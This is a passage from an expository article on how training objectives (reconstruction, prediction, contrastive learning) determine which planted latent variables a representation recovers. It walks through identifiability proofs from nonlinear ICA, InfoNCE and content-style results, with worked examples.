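# How the training objective affects which planted latent variables a model recovers

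## Planted latents, three training objectives and two predictions

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a neural network turns raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into a shorter list of numbers that other programs can then use. Nobody specifies what the numbers should stand for. They result from training, which adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss function, also called the training objective. Researchers want to know whether the numbers correspond to the things that vary in the world behind the data, such as an object's position, its colour and the lighting, and whether a different objective would have changed that correspondence.

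Nobody has the true list of factors behind a photograph, so photographs can't directly test whether a model recovers those factors. Researchers usually use artificial data instead. They choose some hidden variables, generate data from them, train a network on the data alone, and then compare the network's output with the hidden variables. Hidden variables chosen this way are called *planted latents*.

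### A scene with three latents

Suppose a rendering program draws a ball on a grey floor under a single lamp. Three latent variables control each picture: $z_1$ is the ball's position along a track, $z_2$ is the colour of its paint and $z_3$ is the colour of the lamp. The program is the *mixing function* $g$, and the picture is $x = g(z)$. It mixes the latents in that the value of a pixel near the ball depends on all three, because the ball's position determines whether it covers the pixel, and the paint and lamp affect the pixel's colour.

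The *encoder* $f$ is the network under study. It maps $x$ to a representation $\hat z = f(x)$, whose number of dimensions is the *bottleneck width*. The composition $h = f \circ g$ maps the planted latents to this representation, and every claim about recovery is a claim about the form of $h$. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) describe the ideal encoder as one that undoes $g$, but acknowledge that perfect recovery can't be expected. In the ball scene, for example, the pictures don't determine whether position comes first in the list or whether left counts as negative.

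Recovery also requires $g$ to preserve all the information in the latents, so theorems in this field usually assume that $g$ is injective, meaning that different latents always give different observations. If the ball fills the frame, a white ball under a red lamp and a red ball under a white lamp can give identical pixels, and no encoder could then separate the paint colour from the lamp colour. The grey floor removes this ambiguity when it is visible, because it looks different under the two lamps.

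A mixing function can be a short formula or a graphics renderer. Klindt and his co-authors use, among others, $g(z_1, z_2) = (z_1,\, z_2 + z_1^2)$, which maps the plane onto itself and bends its horizontal lines into parabolas. Subtracting $z_1^2$ from the second coordinate undoes it. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) introduces 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 rendered images with ten planted latents: three for an object's position, three for its rotation, two for the colours of the object and ground, and two for the position and colour of a spotlight.

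### Three objectives and the data each consumes

**Reconstruction.** A second network, the decoder $D$, rebuilds the observation from its representation:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb E\,\lVert x - D(f(x)) \rVert^2 .$$

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analyses a common variant in which the encoder receives a noisy or partly masked copy of $x$ and the decoder must restore the clean original. With or without this corruption, the data are single observations, so shuffling the frames of a video doesn't change the loss. *Constrained latent state modeling* (2026) notes that reconstruction trains the representation to reproduce the current observation, with no pressure to keep what would help predict later ones.

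**Next-step prediction.** Here the target is the observation that follows:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{next}} = \mathbb E\,\lVert x_{t+1} - D(f(x_t), a_t) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $a_t$ is the action of an agent in the scene, if there is one. For text, the squared error gives way to $-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$, the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the next token. The data are ordered observations, and shuffling them destroys the task.

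Predicting every pixel of the next frame includes predicting its noise. *Latent prediction* avoids this by moving the target into the representation. The best-known designs are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), in which a small predictor network $P$ estimates the next representation from the present one:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{lat}} = \mathbb E\,\lVert f(x_{t+1}) - P(f(x_t), a_t) \rVert^2 .$$

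The data fix the target in $\mathcal L_{\text{next}}$, but in $\mathcal L_{\text{lat}}$ the encoder produces its own target. This makes *collapse* possible, where the encoder and predictor both return the same fixed vector for every picture, giving a loss of exactly zero even though the model has learned nothing.

Some methods guard against a constant encoder by constraining the representation as a whole. Van Assel et al. require the average of $f(x)f(x)^\top$ over the data to equal the identity matrix. A constant vector $c$ gives $cc^\top$, which has rank one and so cannot be the identity in two or more dimensions. LeJEPA, studied by Klindt et al., pulls the representations of related observations together while a regulariser pushes their overall distribution towards a standard Gaussian. Other methods change the training procedure. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia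 and Yang, 2026) uses a stop-gradient target, so the weight update treats $f(x_{t+1})$ as a fixed number. The constant encoder still has zero loss, so any protection has to come from the path that training takes, and Scardecchia and Yang call some of these mechanisms poorly understood.

**Contrastive learning.** The third objective works with a *positive pair*, two related observations $x$ and $\tilde x$, and with $M$ *negatives* $x_1^-, \dots, x_M^-$ drawn at random from the data. The usual loss is InfoNCE, which Zimmermann and colleagues write as

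$$\mathcal L_{\text{NCE}} = \mathbb E\left[-\log \frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(\tilde x)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^\top f(\tilde x)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)/\tau}}\right],$$

with $\tau$ a constant, the temperature, that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability of picking the true partner out of $M+1$ candidates when similarity of representations is the only guide. Collapse does not pay here. A constant encoder makes all candidates equally similar, and its loss is $\log(M+1)$, the score of blind guessing: about 5.5 with 255 negatives.

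The pairs can be neighbouring video frames or two altered copies of one image. In a planted world, the researcher can also make pairs directly by drawing a second latent vector near the first and rendering both. The training signal depends on both the objective's formula and the rule for drawing pairs.

This complicates any comparison between objectives, because changing the loss often changes the data too. Scardecchia and Yang reduce the problem by training pixel prediction, latent prediction and InfoNCE on the same triples of frame, action and next frame. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) keeps the encoder byte-identical across six objectives, so that they differ only in the signal they use.

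### Retention and coordinates

People often conflate two questions when they ask whether a model has "learned" the ball's position. The first is *retention*, or whether the position can be read from $\hat z$. If pictures that differ only in position always receive the same representation, no later processing can recover the position. The second is whether $\hat z$ represents the latents in separate coordinates. All three may be present in $\hat z$ even though each of its numbers is a blend of position, paint and lamp.

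*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how blending can cause errors. A household robot has to slide a cup to the left without touching a nearby knife. If one learned number mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, a correction meant for the cup may also move the knife, even though the representation contains full information about both. Blending is not always harmful. Klindt and his co-authors prove that a planner whose costs do not change under rotation finds the same plan, at the same cost, in a rotated copy of the true latents. The coordinates therefore matter more when the later use acts on one variable at a time.

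The theory defines two grades of recovery. *Linear identifiability* holds when $\hat z = Az + b$ for some invertible matrix $A$, so the latents are recovered without information loss or nonlinear distortion but may remain mixed. *Permutation identifiability* holds when each learned number is one planted latent, up to order, sign and scale. Both are guarantees about every optimal model, so a single successful training run is evidence for them but does not prove them. Zheng and colleagues stress that preventing collapse ensures neither, since a representation that has not collapsed can still be an arbitrary invertible mixture of the latents.

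### How to score recovery

For a latent with discrete values, the standard test of retention is *linear-probe accuracy*. The researcher freezes the encoder, trains a linear classifier to predict the latent from $\hat z$, and measures its accuracy on fresh data. Pendharkar's planted latent is a single bit, shown as a small patch in the corner of a picture, so chance accuracy is 0.50. He counts the bit as retained at 0.75 or above. He also reports the effective rank, roughly the number of directions the representation uses. If the probe is at chance and the effective rank is high, the encoder dropped this one latent. A low rank may mean collapse, but it may also mean that the pictures are simple. In his second environment, reconstruction keeps the bit perfectly at an effective rank of 3.30, which is below the cutoff of 5 that he sets for calling a loss selective.

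A linear probe misses a latent that the encoder encoded nonlinearly, so Pendharkar also estimates the mutual information between the representation and the bit, which is at most $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The estimate is a lower bound, so a value near zero supports the conclusion that the bit is gone but doesn't prove it.

For continuous latents the corresponding score is $R^2$, the share of a latent's variance that a regression on $\hat z$ explains:

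$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(z_i - \operatorname{Reg}(\hat z))}{\operatorname{Var}(z_i)} .$$

Linear identifiability implies $R^2 = 1$ for every latent under a linear regression. On 3DIdent, Zimmermann and colleagues find that a regression on the raw images reaches an $R^2$ of 5.25%, and that an encoder trained on the true latents reaches 98.67%. These scores serve as low and high reference points for unsupervised encoders.

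The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) measures permutation identifiability. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) defines it as the average absolute correlation between planted latents and learned dimensions under the one-to-one matching that gives the largest total. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) also uses MCC for permutation identifiability and $R^2$ for linear identifiability.

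Two latents are enough to pull the scores apart. Let position $z_1$ and lamp $z_2$ be independent with variance 1, and let the encoder return them rotated by 45 degrees:

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Adding the two lines gives $z_1 = (\hat z_1 + \hat z_2)/\sqrt 2$, and subtracting them gives $z_2$. A linear regression therefore recovers both latents without error, and $R^2 = 1$. But each learned number has an absolute correlation of $1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.71$ with each latent, so both possible matchings tie and MCC is 0.71. Raising $\hat z_1$ by one unit to move the ball also shifts the lamp by the same 0.71. For two independent latents, a rotation cannot lower MCC below 0.71, but the minimum falls as latents are added. An even blend of four gives 0.5, and an even blend of sixteen gives 0.25.

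Trained encoders show the same gap. Zimmermann et al. trained a contrastive encoder on 3DIdent that reached an $R^2$ of 96.43% with an MCC of 54.94%. A second encoder, whose output they confined to a box, had nearly the same $R^2$ (96.73%) but an MCC of 98.31%.

MCC needs watching as well. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the scores on artificial encoders whose quality they knew in advance, and found that MCC can be high for bad reasons:

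- Correlated latents inflate it. Rotate the two latents above by 30 degrees instead of 45, and MCC is 0.87 if they are independent but 0.94 if their correlation is 0.9, with the very same encoder.
- Missing latents may not lower it. If the representation has fewer dimensions than there are latents and the score averages only over matched pairs, an encoder that keeps one latent out of ten can score 1.0. $R^2$ would be near 0.1.
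- Small samples inflate it. With half as many learned dimensions as samples, pure noise scored 0.83 in one of their settings, where $R^2$ correctly stayed near zero.

An MCC figure therefore means little without the $R^2$ beside it, and Joshi and colleagues also recommend reporting the score of a random encoder.

### Two predictions

The literature on identifiability predicts that recovery depends on a match between the training objective and the planted world. Every loss carries assumptions about how the latents vary and how related observations are linked, and the optimal encoder is guaranteed to invert $g$, up to a known ambiguity, only when those assumptions hold. For InfoNCE, Zimmermann and his co-authors assume that the similarity measure in the loss has the same form as the distribution that generates positive pairs. Klindt and colleagues make the general point that identifiability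 is "always a joint statement" about the world and the learner. Changing the objective while keeping the world fixed can therefore lead a model to recover different latents, or the same latents in different coordinates. A model may still recover the latents when the objective and world don't match, but experiments are needed to measure how well.

On the natural abstraction view, which comes from AI alignment research, capable learners in the same environment should instead end up with largely the same latents, whatever their training. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) supplies the mathematics. It defines natural latents as variables that several parts of the world each reveal, as any small patch of a bicycle shows the colour of the whole, and that account for all the dependence between those parts. The theorem covers only two idealised reasoners who already agree in their predictions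 about the observations and who each have latents that fully explain how the parts interact. Natural latents do not exist in every world, and where they do, the theorem fixes them only up to an invertible relabelling, so it does not determine their coordinates. The paper presents the step from this result to trained networks as an expectation. It states that convergence across many kinds of minds was not its main focus, and that "we should intuitively expect" systems with limited bandwidth to represent these variables often.

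## Proofs that auxiliary variables and contrastive learning recover the latents

The identifiability literature grew out of *independent component analysis* (ICA), a family of methods for separating independent signals that have been mixed together. ICA recovers every signal up to order, sign and scale if the mixing is linear and at most one signal is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that the observations alone do not determine the signals if the mixing function can be any smooth invertible map. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) starts from this result as the obstacle to proving that the signals can be recovered.

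### Independence alone does not determine the latents

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent standard normal variables. Their joint density depends only on the distance $r$ from the origin. Let $T$ rotate each point about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance, say $22.5° \times r^2$, so that $(1,0)$ moves to about $(0.92, 0.38)$ and $(2,0)$ moves to $(0,2)$. This map is smooth and invertible, and because it only rotates each circle around the origin, it leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The two coordinates of $z' = T(z)$ are therefore also independent standard normals, although each depends on both $z_1$ and $z_2$.

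A world with latents $z$ and mixing function $g$ produces the same distribution of observations as a world with latents $z' = T(z)$ and mixing function $g \circ T^{-1}$, so the two cannot be distinguished from any number of single observations. Non-Gaussian latents resolve this ambiguity in linear ICA, but not when the mixing is nonlinear. Any continuous latent can be stretched into a standard normal, so one can stretch each latent, twist them together and undo the stretch to get different latents with the same distribution.

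The 1999 construction works directly on the observations. Take any two observed variables, such as the brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ of two pixels, and define

$$y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1),$$

which is the rank of $x_2$ among the values that occur together with this $x_1$. Whatever $x_1$ is, $y_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so it is independent of $x_1$. If independence were the only criterion, the brightness of the first pixel would pass as a recovered latent. In the ball scene, that brightness blends all three latents.

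One way to make the latents recoverable is to restrict $g$. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2023) lists results for linear mixtures followed by a separate nonlinearity on each output, and for maps that preserve distances locally. Such restrictions are hard to justify when $g$ is a graphics renderer. Most authors instead leave $g$ general and give the learner more than single observations.

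### How an auxiliary variable rules out the twist

An *auxiliary variable* $u$ is something the learner observes alongside $x$ and that changes the distribution of the latents. It can be the time, a class label, the previous frame or an accompanying sound. Hyvärinen and colleagues assume that the latents are independent once $u$ is known:

$$\log p(z \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^n q_i(z_i, u).$$

Suppose $u$ indicates which of two segments of a recording a sample comes from. In segment A, both latents are standard normal. In segment B, $z_1$ has variance 4 and $z_2$ is unchanged. The twist $T$ still gives independent coordinates in A, but in B the samples form an ellipse, which the twist bends into an S-shape whose coordinates depend on each other. An encoder whose outputs must be independent in both segments therefore can't return $T(z)$.

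The change between segments also gives a training signal. If the segments are equally long, the best possible classifier of "B or A?" has log-odds

$$\log\frac{p(x \mid B)}{p(x \mid A)} = \tfrac{3}{8}\, z_1^2 - \log 2 .$$

The mixing function contributes the same volume factor to both densities, so the factor cancels in their ratio. The classifier receives only $x$ as input, but it must compute $z_1^2$ to classify well. If we add a third segment C, in which only $z_2$ has variance 4, the log-odds of C against A are $\frac38 z_2^2 - \log 2$. If the last hidden layer of an optimal three-way classifier has two units, each unit is a linear combination of $z_1^2$ and $z_2^2$, plus a constant. Linear ICA can then separate the two squares because they are independent and non-Gaussian within any one segment.

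This is *time-contrastive learning*, which Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) introduced in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. A network learns to predict which time segment each observation came from, and linear ICA on its features recovers the sources up to point-wise transformations. In the example, the transformation is squaring, so the features do not show whether the ball is left or right of the centre.

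Time-contrastive learning needs latents whose distributions change over time. In 2017 the same two researchers proposed *permutation-contrastive learning*, which needs latents whose present value depends on their past. The network is trained to distinguish real consecutive pairs $(x_t, x_{t-1})$ from pairs $(x_t, x_{t^*})$ whose second time is random. The auxiliary variable $u$ is the previous observation. Hyvärinen and colleagues report that this works even for latents with identical distributions, as long as their dependence over time is non-Gaussian enough. Gaussian latents need different autocorrelations, meaning they change at different rates.

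### The general theorem and where 2n + 1 comes from

Hyvärinen and colleagues bring both methods under one theorem. The learner receives real pairs $(x,u)$ and shuffled pairs $(x,u^*)$, where $u^*$ comes from a different observation, and separates them by logistic regression with a function of the form

$$r(x,u) = \sum_{i=1}^n \psi_i(f_i(x), u).$$

Each learned number $\hat z_i = f_i(x)$ may interact with $u$ but not with the other learned numbers, which matches the assumption that the latents are independent given $u$.

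With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the optimal $r(x,u)$ equals $\log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x)$. Writing $p(x \mid u)$ in terms of the latents adds a volume factor that depends on $g$ but not on $u$. Subtracting the same equation at a reference value $u_0$ removes both this factor and $\log p(x)$:

$$\sum_i \big[\psi_i(\hat z_i,u) - \psi_i(\hat z_i,u_0)\big] = \sum_i \big[q_i(z_i,u) - q_i(z_i,u_0)\big]. \tag{1}$$

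Both sides are sums of one-variable functions, but on the left the variables are the learned numbers and on the right they are the planted latents. Treat each $z_i$ as a function of $\hat z$ and differentiate with respect to two different learned numbers, $\hat z_j$ and $\hat z_k$. The left side vanishes because none of its terms contains both. Writing $\Delta q_i$ for $q_i(z_i,u)-q_i(z_i,u_0)$, the right side gives

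$$\sum_i \left[ \Delta q_i''\, \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \hat z_j}\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \hat z_k} + \Delta q_i'\, \frac{\partial^2 z_i}{\partial \hat z_j\, \partial \hat z_k} \right] = 0 .$$

For a fixed $j$ and $k$, this is a linear equation in $2n$ unknowns: $n$ products of first derivatives and $n$ second derivatives. The unknowns do not depend on $u$, so each additional value of $u$ gives another equation in the same unknowns. If $2n$ of these equations are linearly independent, all the unknowns must be zero. Because the products of first derivatives are zero, no $z_i$ can change with both $\hat z_j$ and $\hat z_k$. Each planted latent therefore depends on exactly one learned number.

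The theorem's *variability condition* requires enough independent equations. At every point there must be $2n+1$ values of $u$, one of them the reference, for which the $2n$ vectors of coefficients $(\Delta q_1', \dots, \Delta q_n', \Delta q_1'', \dots, \Delta q_n'')$ are linearly independent. Two latents require five values of $u$, and ten require 21. Hyvärinen and colleagues single this out as the only assumption they can't call weak or natural.

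The condition fails if the lamp in the ball scene has the same distribution for every $u$, because its two entries are then zero in all of these vectors. The paper proves that it also fails whenever $u$ acts on each latent through a single statistic, such as the variance of a normal latent. For a normal latent with variance $\sigma^2$, the first and second derivatives of $q_i$ are $-z_i/\sigma^2$ and $-1/\sigma^2$, so changing the variance only rescales the pair $(z_i, 1)$. The vectors then span at most $n$ dimensions, however many segments the recording has. A Gaussian time series with its past as $u$ is another example. In these single-statistic cases, a linear mixture remains, as in the three-segment example, and linear ICA has to undo it.

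When the condition holds, each learned number is an invertible function of one planted latent. This is slightly weaker than permutation identifiability because the function may be curved, so a linear regression could have an $R^2$ below 1 even though the encoder has separated the latents. The proof also requires an invertible encoder, which the authors hope is unnecessary in practice.

### The same guarantee from a likelihood

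A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) is a generative model with an encoder and a decoder, trained to raise a lower bound on the likelihood of the data. The usual version assumes one fixed distribution for the latents, often a standard normal, so the twist applies to it without any change. Khemakhem and colleagues made the latent distribution depend on $u$ in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2020), which Matthes and colleagues describe as an extension of the auxiliary-variable theory. The result is the *identifiable VAE*, or iVAE. Its bound is

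$$\log p(x \mid u) \;\ge\; \mathbb E_{q(z \mid x,u)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x,u)\,\Vert\, p(z \mid u)\big).$$

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds $x$. For Gaussian noise with fixed variance, it is the negative squared reconstruction error, up to constants. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises encoder outputs that don't fit the latent distribution for the current $u$.

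A short calculation shows why this can work without negatives or shuffled pairs. Suppose the trained model matches $p(x \mid u)$ for every $u$, and ignore observation noise. The true world and the model then give two expressions for the same density:

$$\sum_i q_i(z_i,u) + \log\lvert\det J_{g^{-1}}(x)\rvert = \sum_i \hat q_i(\hat z_i,u) + \log\lvert\det J_f(x)\rvert ,$$

where $\hat q_i$ is the model's own log-density for latent $i$ and $J$ denotes a matrix of derivatives. Subtracting the same line at $u_0$ removes both determinants and leaves equation (1), with $\hat q_i$ in place of $\psi_i$. From there the argument is the same as before.

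Much of the guarantee therefore comes from the extra variable $u$ and the assumption about how it acts on the latents. The model must learn how the density of $x$ changes with $u$, either by classification or by maximum likelihood. These differ in practical difficulty, since an iVAE needs a decoder that models everything in the observation, and its bound equals the likelihood only if the encoder's distribution $q(z \mid x,u)$ is flexible enough. Still, a model trained by reconstruction with an informative $u$ may recover latents that the same architecture would leave entangled without it.

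### InfoNCE on a sphere, step by step

In InfoNCE, the second observation of a positive pair serves as the auxiliary variable. Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem relies on a loss that matches the distribution of partners, and it doesn't require independent latents.

The planted latents $z$ are uniform on the unit sphere in $N$ dimensions. The partner $\tilde z$ follows a *von Mises–Fisher distribution*, the analogue of a normal distribution on a sphere, with density

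$$p(\tilde z \mid z) = C_p^{-1}\, e^{\kappa\, z^\top \tilde z}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how tightly partners cluster around $z$. At $\kappa = 10$, the density of partners 60 degrees from $z$ is $e^{-5} \approx 0.007$ times the density at $z$. The mixing function $g$ can be any differentiable injective map. The encoder's output vectors all have the same length, which training can adjust.

**From InfoNCE to a cross-entropy.** The denominator of InfoNCE contains a sum over $M$ negatives, which is $M$ times their average. As $M$ grows, that average approaches an expectation and the single positive term becomes negligible. The loss minus $\log M$ therefore tends to

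$$-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\big[h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)\big] + \mathbb E_z \log \mathbb E_{z^-}\big[e^{h(z)^\top h(z^-)/\tau}\big],$$

where $h = f \circ g$ as before. The first term, *alignment*, is low when partners have similar representations. The second, *uniformity*, is low when the representations spread out. Wang and Isola derived this split in 2020.

Zimmermann and colleagues then use the uniform distribution of the latents. It turns the expectation over negatives into an integral over the sphere, divided by the sphere's area. The integral is exactly the normalising constant $C_h(z)$ of the density

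$$q_h(\tilde z \mid z) = C_h(z)^{-1}\, e^{h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)/\tau}.$$

So up to a constant, the limiting loss is the cross-entropy between $p(\tilde z \mid z)$, the true distribution of partners, and $q_h(\tilde z \mid z)$, the distribution that the encoder implies. Minimising InfoNCE fits $q_h$ to $p$ by adjusting only the encoder.

**From the cross-entropy to dot products.** A cross-entropy reaches its minimum exactly when the two distributions agree. Agreement is possible here, because $h(z) = \sqrt{\tau\kappa}\, z$ achieves it, so every optimal encoder has $q_h = p$. At $\tilde z = z$ the exponent of $p$ is $\kappa$. If the encoder's outputs have length $\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$, the exponent of $q_h$ is also $\kappa$, and the normalising constants must be equal. Cancelling them everywhere leaves

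$$h(z)^\top h(\tilde z) = \tau\kappa\; z^\top \tilde z \qquad \text{for all } z, \tilde z .$$

**From dot products to a rotation.** Let $r = \sqrt{\tau\kappa}$, and let $e_1, \dots, e_N$ be the unit vectors along the latent axes. Because $h$ preserves dot products up to the factor $r^2$, the vectors $a_i = h(e_i)/r$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The same identity gives $h(z)^\top a_i = r z_i$ for any $z$. The coordinates of $h(z)$ along the $a_i$ are therefore the planted latents times $r$, so $h(z) = rAz$ for an orthogonal matrix $A$. Zimmermann and colleagues reach the same conclusion by differentiating the identity with respect to $z$ and $\tilde z$.

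The encoder has inverted an unknown nonlinear renderer up to a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The sphere theorem can't remove the rotation, because the uniform distribution and the von Mises–Fisher density depend only on lengths and dot products, so rotated latents would produce the same distribution of pairs. In the previous section's terms, the theorem gives linear identifiability but not permutation identifiability. It also requires a global minimum, infinitely many negatives, and partners whose distribution has exactly the assumed form. The paper describes an exact match as unlikely on real data and uses experiments to test how much a mismatch matters.

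### Why some distances fix the axes

Planted latents such as position and colour usually each have their own range, so a box describes them better than a sphere. Zimmermann and colleagues extend the proof to any *convex body*, including boxes. The latents are uniform in the body, and the partner $\tilde z$ of a latent $z$ has density proportional to $e^{-\delta(z,\tilde z)}$, where $\delta$ is a distance that comes from a norm. The loss replaces the dot product with $-\delta$.

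The first two steps carry over. At the optimum, the encoder preserves distances instead of dot products, up to a constant factor. Mankiewicz proved in 1972 that a distance-preserving map from one convex body onto another must be affine. The encoder therefore recovers the latents up to an affine map.

The choice of distance determines whether the axes can still mix. Let $\delta$ be the $L^\alpha$ distance, $\left(\sum_i \lvert z_i - \tilde z_i\rvert^\alpha\right)^{1/\alpha}$, and rotate the vector $(1,0)$ by 45 degrees to $(0.71, 0.71)$. Its length is 1 for every $\alpha$ before the rotation, but afterwards it is 1.41 for $\alpha = 1$, 1 for $\alpha = 2$ and 0.84 for $\alpha = 4$. Only the Euclidean distance, $\alpha = 2$, is unchanged by the rotation. In the plane, the points at Euclidean distance 1 from the origin form a circle, which looks the same after any rotation, while the points at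 $L^1$ distance 1 form a diamond, which looks the same only after quarter turns and certain reflections.

For $\alpha \ne 2$, the only linear maps that preserve $L^\alpha$ lengths reorder the axes and flip signs. Zimmermann and colleagues use this fact to prove permutation identifiability for $\alpha \ge 1$, $\alpha \ne 2$. When $\alpha = 1$, changes in the latents follow a Laplace distribution, and a typical step is concentrated in a few latents.

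The shape of the latent space can also fix the axes. If the latents fill a cube and the distance is Euclidean, an encoder confined to an identical cube can only permute and reflect the axes, because no other rotation maps a cube onto itself. Zimmermann and colleagues say this is probably why their box-confined encoders got high permutation scores with normally distributed pairs.

### Other contrastive losses and uneven latents

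InfoNCE is not special among contrastive losses. Matthes and colleagues prove similar results for four of them: InfoNCE, noise-contrastive estimation (which separates real from random pairs by logistic regression), a modified spectral contrastive loss, and the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan objective. They also allow the latents to have a non-uniform distribution $p(z)$, provided that partners follow

$$p(\tilde z \mid z) = \frac{Q(\tilde z)}{Z(z)}\, e^{-d(z,\tilde z)} ,$$

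where $Q$ may favour some regions over others and $Z$ is the normaliser. Since $Q$ doesn't have to split into one factor per latent, the latents can depend on each other even when $z$ is known. The learner measures dissimilarity as $d(\hat z, \tilde{\hat z}) + a(\hat z) + b(\tilde{\hat z})$, with two extra trained functions $a$ and $b$.

At the optimum, three of the losses make the negative of this dissimilarity equal to the log of the ratio between the density of a positive pair and that of a random pair. InfoNCE does the same up to a term that depends only on the first member of the pair. Substituting the formula for partners gives $a = \log Z$ and $b = \log p - \log Q$ for the extra functions. These functions account for every term that depends on only one member of the pair, so the distance term must match the planted distance. The rest of the proof resembles the convex-body argument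 and shows that the model recovers the latents up to an affine map.

Standard InfoNCE has no function $b$, which amounts to assuming $Q = p$. This assumption holds when the latents are uniform and $Q$ is constant, so the convex-body theorem is a special case. It fails if $Q$ is constant but the ball spends most of its time at one end of the track, and adding $b$ to the loss corrects for this.

For distances of the form $\sum_i (\lvert z_i - \tilde z_i\rvert/\sigma_i)^\beta$, the paper proves permutation identifiability for every positive $\beta$ except 2, where it is provably impossible. The theorem requires the learner to use the right $d$, which the authors call a strong restriction. They do not claim to generalise the theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues, which covers distributions that no distance of this kind describes.

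### Latents that the pairs never change

In the theorems above, every latent can change between the two members of a pair. Practitioners often make pairs by *augmentation* instead. They crop, recolour or flip an image in ways that should leave its meaning intact. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) models this by dividing the latents into *content* $c$, which is identical in both members, and *style* $s$, which may change. If the pairs in the ball scene differ only in paint and lamp colour, position is content and the two colours are style.

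They study an encoder with as many outputs as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, trained to minimise

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(f(x)),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the representation. InfoNCE approximates this objective when it has many negatives. An encoder that returns only content, stretched to a uniform distribution, makes the first term zero and the entropy as large as possible. Every optimal encoder must therefore do both. If its output depended on style, some pairs with positive probability would have different representations, so it can't. The uniform output then forces the map from content to representation to be invertible.

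The theorem guarantees *block identifiability*, meaning that the representation contains all of the content and nothing else. The learned content can still differ from the true content by any invertible map, including the twist. The proof uses the rank construction from the 1999 impossibility result to transform the content to a uniform distribution. Although this guarantee is weaker, the theorem allows arbitrary dependence among the latents, including content that causes style.

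As with iVAE, the guarantee does not require negatives. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove the same recovery for a generative model that matches the likelihood of pairs, and for an invertible encoder trained on the alignment term alone. All versions require that each style variable has some chance of changing, and that its changes cover an open range of values. Real augmentations may violate this, since a crop tends to change several latents together. In the paper's simulations, an encoder with fewer outputs than content variables kept a mixture of the content, and one with more used the extra outputs for style, because that raises the entropy.

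*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) examines how such pairs affect an encoder that should recover all the latents on a sphere. Its *diversity condition* requires that a positive partner be able to fall in every region that the latents occupy. Formally, for almost every $z$, any region with probability zero under $p(\tilde z \mid z)$ must also have probability zero under $p(z)$. The von Mises–Fisher distribution satisfies this condition because its density is positive on the whole sphere, but a pair-making rule that holds some latents fixed violates it.

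Suppose $z = (c, s)$ lies on the sphere and both members of a pair share $c$. The authors prove that InfoNCE then has a strictly lower loss for some distorted encoder than for any rotation. Their example shrinks the style part and rescales the result back to length 1:

$$h_\lambda(c,s) = \frac{(c, \lambda s)}{\lVert (c,\lambda s)\rVert}, \qquad \lambda < 1 .$$

For a pair in which $c$ accounts for half of the squared length and the two style parts are perpendicular, the dot product of the two representations is 0.5 without distortion and rises to $0.5/0.905 \approx 0.55$ with $\lambda = 0.9$. The distortion also makes the uniformity term worse, but for $\lambda$ close to 1 this effect is second order in $1-\lambda$, while the improvement in alignment is first order. A slight distortion therefore always lowers the loss. This agrees with the content-and-style theorem, in which the optimal encoder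 drops style altogether. More data or a larger network would not change the result, because it concerns the minimum of the loss.

A possible repair is to draw the negatives from latents with the same $c$. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that rotations are then optimal, but not that they are the only optima. When style has at least two dimensions, rotating the style part by an angle that depends on $c$ preserves all dot products between points with equal $c$. The loss never includes pairs with different $c$, so this distortion doesn't change it. Zaliaduonis and colleagues conclude that the network architecture has to select the undistorted solution. Drawing exact negatives would also require knowing $c$, although several augmentations of the same image can stand in for them.

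The diversity condition rules out more cases than this theorem shows to fail. In a video where the ball moves at most a few centimetres per frame, a frame's partner never shows the ball at the far end of the track, so the condition fails even though every latent changes. The theorem's counterexample doesn't apply here because it needs latents that stay exactly fixed.

### Losses as assumptions about the latents

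Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, generalise the step from InfoNCE to a cross-entropy. Let $R(\hat z,\hat z')$ be the distribution of the representations of related observations, and let $P_\theta(\hat z,\hat z')$ be a latent model that the researcher assumes. Their objective, which training maximises, is

$$-\mathrm{KL}\big(R \,\Vert\, P_\theta\big) = \mathbb E_R\big[\log P_\theta(\hat z,\hat z')\big] + H_R[\hat z,\hat z'] .$$

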